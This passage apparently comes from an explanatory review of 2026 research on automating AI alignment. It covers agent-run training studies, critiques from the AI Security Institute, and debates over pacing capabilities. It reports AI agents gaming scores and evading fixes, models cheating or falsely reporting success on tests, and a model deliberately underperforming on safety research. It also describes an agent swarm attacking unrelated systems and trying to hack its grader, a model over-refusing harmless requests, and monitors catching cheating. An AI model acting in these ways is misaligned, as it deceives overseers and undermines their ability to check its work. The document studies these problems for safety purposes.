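so the training still favours A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.21 and the training favours B.

### How far the April result goes

The gap between the agents' score of 0.97 and the two researchers' 0.23 overstates the agents' advantage over people. The researchers had a week to tune existing methods, while the agents had a total of 800 hours and could invent new ones. The agents could also request a score as often as they liked, and anyone who tries enough variations and keeps the best will keep some that scored well by luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that unlimited scoring made cheating worse, but found that a cap helped only when it was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

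As a better test, the researchers applied two of the agents' methods to new datasets in mathematics and computer code, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. This method relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

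The agents' work produced no demonstrated improvement to a commercial model. Wen and colleagues tried the "witness" method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, and gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. (Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, although others had scored higher.) The untrained model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspected that they had asked for those preferences in too simple a way, and they had tried only one method, so the failure doesn't show that such methods can't work on large models.

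Some agents also cheated by exploiting patterns in the data or weaknesses in the scoring to get a high score without solving the problem. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Some of the tricks also worked on test questions chosen to differ from the training data, although such questions are a standard way to catch a method that has learned the wrong thing. Wen and colleagues therefore recommended testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

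The experiment offers some support for Leike's old premise that evaluation is easier than generation. The researchers could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. But the researchers expected this to change if future agents were trained only for high scores, and warned of an "alien science" whose results people could not follow.

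### Ten alignment failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is a stand-in for a future problem. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) turned to faults that models already have. Its original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revision narrowed the title and qualified the claim that the agents' methods preserved a model's general abilities, saying that they "largely" did. The main results did not change.

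The study covered ten failures, each in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, one group of agents surveyed the literature, then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to fix it. Each of the five proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After an AI monitor checked the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours in total. The rules prohibited training on test data or on answers written by a stronger model.

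Three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero however well it does on the others, so an agent can't succeed by perfecting a single benchmark.

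The best methods produced these results, as charted in the study's first version:

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
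| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
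| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user | 26% |

The low figure for sycophancy is partly due to the scoring. The winning method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, which implies that it closed less than 10% on the third.

Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents, which tested the same failure in a different setting. The hidden benchmark for prompt injection, for example, tested the model while it used software tools. The top-scoring method beat the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Audits with Petri, Anthropic's automated audit tool, showed improvements for almost every failure. These results are much better evidence than high scores on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, and better than anything from April.

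The methods reduced the models' other abilities more than the first version's wording suggested. The ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the study's capability check because its tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers submitted 30 ideas and could spend up to eight hours on each. For every one of these failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, and a researcher cost $150 an hour.

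The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they could not fix them, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The chance to fix an idea matters a great deal when a method scores zero for failing on one benchmark. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and a researcher who saw those results might well have repaired one of the ideas in an afternoon. Picking the best of 150 attempts also raises the agents' figure through luck. If the methods were all equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would score about 8 points above its true level. Chen and colleagues did not consider the comparison direct, and took it as evidence that agents can supply many promising ideas for people to refine.

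Human and agent ideas were sometimes very similar. For deception, the best human and agent proposals both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without any, using its own honest answers as examples. The agent added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it read.

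Chen and colleagues also found that agents performed similarly in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. But all the agents had read the same survey of earlier research, most of it presumably done by people, so the comparison shows only that they did not need a further human suggestion on these problems.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Most of the August experiments used a strong AI to repair much weaker ones, but Leike's plan requires each generation of AI to help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The two are close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index that combines many capability benchmarks. The early version had received some training relevant to alignment but lacked most of what Anthropic normally provides.

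Sonnet 5 could create training examples but could not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten failures together, as measured by Petri, without making any significantly worse. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 needed about 2,400 examples, while published methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands or more.

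This is the study's most important result for the question of pace, because it involved a leading commercial model and a supervisor slightly weaker than its student. It is still far from showing that Sonnet 5 could replace Anthropic's alignment team. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that graded it, and the audit covered only ten failures. The researchers also did not check whether the improvement would survive further heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks. A difference of two points on the index is also little evidence about supervising a model that people can no longer understand.

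In the August study, an AI monitor and a second AI review found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most cases involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the 39 was the method reported for any failure. The true rate could be higher because the monitors may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues noted that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

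### Choosing what to measure

By August 2026, agents could search for solutions to a well-defined alignment problem faster and more cheaply than people could. Wen and colleagues had already concluded in April that designing the tests was becoming the main difficulty, rather than having ideas and testing them. Results in the August study depended heavily on that design. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Three teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their gains almost disappeared on the benchmarks they had not seen.

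Even a broad set of tests can reward the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues had twelve agents spend a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version reached 48 out of 100, but it was safer largely because it was less willing to help, and it refused too many harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and written a rule against it, so they chose a version that scored 22 instead.

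In both studies, people decided what counted as success. For the August study, they also read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to check that it measured the intended fault. This work lacks clear criteria, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that errors in such work may go unnoticed. The work is also slower for failures that emerge only over days of activity, and Chen and colleagues feared that this could let capabilities pull ahead. A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues proposed training a model to predict such failures from the history of earlier models, but have not yet built one.

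## May to December 2026: objections to the results, and measurements of the pace

The plan to automate alignment research eventually requires AI to help decide what counts as success. The main objection in 2026 was that nobody knows how to train an AI to do this well. Meanwhile, outside evaluators found that AI was already speeding up capabilities research, which leaves less time to learn how.

### Why honest research could still mislead

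Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute set out the objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026). They assume that the plan starts with an AI that is not scheming. This AI helps researchers study its successor and produce a safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming either. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps assess the next AI. Each assessment must therefore also consider whether people will be able to check the successor's own research.

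The assessment depends on tasks that people are bad at judging. Researchers test an AI's honesty, examine its internal activity or experiment on weaker models, because a company can't give the AI the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does. They then decide how much they can learn from the results about the AI they are worried about.

They also have to combine results that may share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next AI is safe but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company starts with a 50% probability that the AI is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the probability stays at 50% in that case and is about 5%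 overall. Treating the papers as independent would then understate the risk about fiftyfold, even if none of them contained a mistake of its own.

People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's errors to be harder to catch. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Other mistakes may be too strange for reviewers to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one AI are likely to make the same mistakes, and they can produce so much work that reviewers rush. Some of their arguments may eventually rely on concepts that no person understands. If agents also design the metrics, a hidden flaw in one metric will affect all the research that tries to improve scores on it.

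In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. That mistake slowed progress in physics, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the error, and the damage might be permanent.

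In this scenario, the company could become confident of something false without any sabotage, even if every AI did its work as well as its training allowed. Showing that the research agents are honest would not answer this objection. A single decisive test of the successor would answer it, because it would leave little to interpret or combine, but nobody has such a test.

The argument shows how the plan could fail, but it doesn't estimate how likely failure is. It also gives reasons, but no measurements, for thinking that errors will be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Today's models do make many errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. They acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, but they worry about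 later models, whose work will be much harder for people to check. They propose measuring the danger by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, also using AI, tries to find them.

### Training an AI to make these judgments

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for work that people judge badly. One is to train them on a related task that people can grade, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and so learn enough about models to design a better test. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the agent may learn only how models behave in those tests. Researchers also can't confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can judge the harder task, which they can't do well. They would need either a theory that reliably predicts which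 skills carry over or a better way to judge the work.

Scalable oversight is an attempt at the latter. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite conclusions until they reach one disputed step, and a person judges only that step. This works best when that step determines whether the whole argument is correct, as in a mathematical proof. In a safety assessment, the step might be how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, and experts may disagree about that too. Splitting up the problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has shown how often that is true of alignment research. Existing methods also have no satisfactory way to combine the parts when each is a probability and they share assumptions, as the ten papers do.

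The objection applies much more to some alignment work than to the rest. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the field into empirical research, which runs experiments with a given goal; conceptual research, which works out what the goal should be and how to measure it; and direct work, which makes a particular AI more aligned. By this division, the agents in the August study were mostly doing empirical research when they searched for training methods that raised a score. Claude Sonnet 5 was doing something closer to direct work when it wrote training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8. People did the conceptual work of choosing the benchmarks.

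Cotton-Barratt expects empirical research to become automated largely as a by-product of automating capabilities research, since the two need nearly the same skills. He therefore sees little reason to speed up this automation and more reason to prepare better things for the research to measure. Conceptual research is most exposed to the objection because it lacks a clear sign of progress. He thinks that if AI could do conceptual research well, the alignment problem would be more or less solved, since that AI could also work out how to automate the other two types and how far to trust the results.

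Direct work falls in between. Developers might find a training process that produces aligned AI before they can measure alignment accurately. Raising the best available score could then make the AI worse than following their best judgment would. But they would have trouble knowing that the process worked, and would face the same uncertainty with each new generation of AI.

An experiment at Meta gives some evidence that designing measurements is harder for agents than improving scores. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, asked an agent running on Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 to build benchmarks of research ability and revise them over ten rounds. When the agent worked alone, it produced a benchmark too easy to tell strong models apart: Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the design, scored 98 out of 100. With one sentence of human direction, the agent built two benchmarks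 on which Opus 5 scored 83 and 91. With a detailed plan and source material chosen by a person, those scores fell to 66 and 84.

The results include only one run without human direction, and each benchmark had only ten tasks. Because a hard benchmark may still measure the wrong thing, AI judges also checked the designs, and they rejected the unaided agent's work more often. In one case, the judges found that evidence files meant to be neutral gave away the answers. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less help as models improve, but for now the help that mattered was a person deciding in detail what to measure and how.

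### What partial automation does to the pace

Alignment research can speed up and still fall behind if AI automates a larger share of capabilities research. Chen and colleagues worried about this happening with failures that emerge only in long runs. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) raised the same possibility in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* because safety is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour.

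A simple formula gives a sense of the scale. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose AI does its share of the work ten times faster than people did. If it takes over 80% of alignment research, the speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. If it takes over 95% of capabilities research, the speed-up is 1 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 6.9. In one year, the company would do about as much alignment research as it used to do in 3.6 years, and about as much capabilities research as it used to do in 6.9 years.

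Faster AI can't close this gap, because people still do 20% of alignment research, which limits the overall speed-up to 5 times. Making the AI twice as fast raises the speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.2 times, whereas doing the human part twice as fast raises it to 5.6. A company in this position would gain most from finding more people who can do the fuzzy work or learning to automate it.

The percentages are invented, and the formula leaves out a lot. It assumes that people and AI take turns, that computing power is plentiful, and that a year of research is worth the same in both fields. Alignment might need much less work than capabilities, so it could keep up even if its research moved more slowly.

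### What researchers have measured

The most detailed measurement of the pace comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

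METR based this partly on Anthropic's index of capability benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the pace about 1.8 times, which is what the formula gives if AI does half the work ten times faster. That is a big effect, but half the work is well short of the 95% in the illustration.

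Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

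But some capabilities research is poorly specified. Capabilities researchers need hard benchmarks too, and the agent at Meta needed detailed human direction to build them. Until such work can be automated, it should slow capabilities research down.

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind that alignment researchers also find easiest to do with AI, and does not measure progress in alignment. In March, Chan and colleagues recommended that companies directly compare the automation of safety and capabilities research by testing AI on both kinds of work and surveying both groups of staff. The nearest equivalent for alignment is Anthropic's informal poll of its alignment managers in late 2025, which implied a productivity gain of about 11–33%. That poll is a year old and did not include the capabilities teams.

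A large benchmark spanning alignment research would help, but none exists yet. Existing tests, such as AuditBench for auditing models, are narrower. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) called for someone to build a broad one and pointed out that it could also reveal whether a model deliberately does poor work on safety. OpenAI had caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks, so the sabotage that Bowkis and colleagues set aside is a practical concern. The proposed benchmark would contain only measurable tasks, so a model could do well on it and still be bad at deciding which tasks are worth measuring.

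### Slowing capabilities down

If alignment research can't keep pace with capabilities, the alternative is to slow capabilities down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that capabilities might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development.

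Amodei had written in 2025 that people could not stop AI progress but could steer it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. He gave two reasons for his change of emphasis. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it.

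He also thought extra time had become more useful. Studying the alignment of AI agents in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but the models of 2026 could deceive and cheat, so researchers could learn from them. He believed an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

At the pace in the illustration, one or two years would provide about four to seven years' worth of alignment research. Nobody knows how much research remains, so it is unclear whether that would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up the research. Since the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, he wanted companies to pause as soon as possible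 while governments tried to negotiate an international slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted the time to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and related projects.

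The AI Futures Project's model predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. He expected more from another Anthropic commitment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei proposed as a starting point for legislation would delay it by 126 days. In the meantime, companies would keep using their previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

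Days of delay are a poor measure of what Anthropic might gain from the six weeks. If the staff it is moving can do work that AI can't, they could speed up the part of alignment research that limits the rest. But engineers who are good at making models more capable may not be good at deciding what a safety test shows, and it is unclear from Amodei's announcement how many of them will do that work. One reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) also wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have the same access as employees, and they would be better able to tell.

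Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to the strategy behind Amodei's essay in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push its competitors to adopt them, in what he calls a race to the top, but he admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replied that this is a bad trade-off if even the top is "woefully inadequate", as he believes it is. He supported several of Amodei's proposals for legislation, but complained that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the right choices can make the risks very small.

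### Relying on AI to find the solution

Some people expect the decisive alignment research to come very late. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) proposed that, without a global pause, the leading companies could stop together for as long as they were ahead of less careful rivals, perhaps a few months, and spend that time on alignment research with AIs just short of superintelligence. He called the plan dangerous but found it hard to think of a better one in that situation. Waiting gives the companies more capable AIs to do the research, but the research is also harder for people to check, and they have very little time to check it.

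Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, said in November that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down (Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, 2026). According to Patel's introduction, Christiano thinks that better scoring and fixes for reward hacking will help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AIs will find the solution while rapidly improving one another.

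Automated alignment researchers may have to start soon and work very fast. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) cited OpenAI's prediction that AI might be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months. He wrote that the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That would be almost twenty times the average pace over those years. For alignment research to speed up as much, people could do only about a twentieth of the work, even if AI did the rest instantly. AI would have to make nearly all the judgments that Bowkis and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to train it to make.

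Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms before that point and not resume until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the technology midway, and the companies would then have to keep going despite clear signs that their models were getting out of control.
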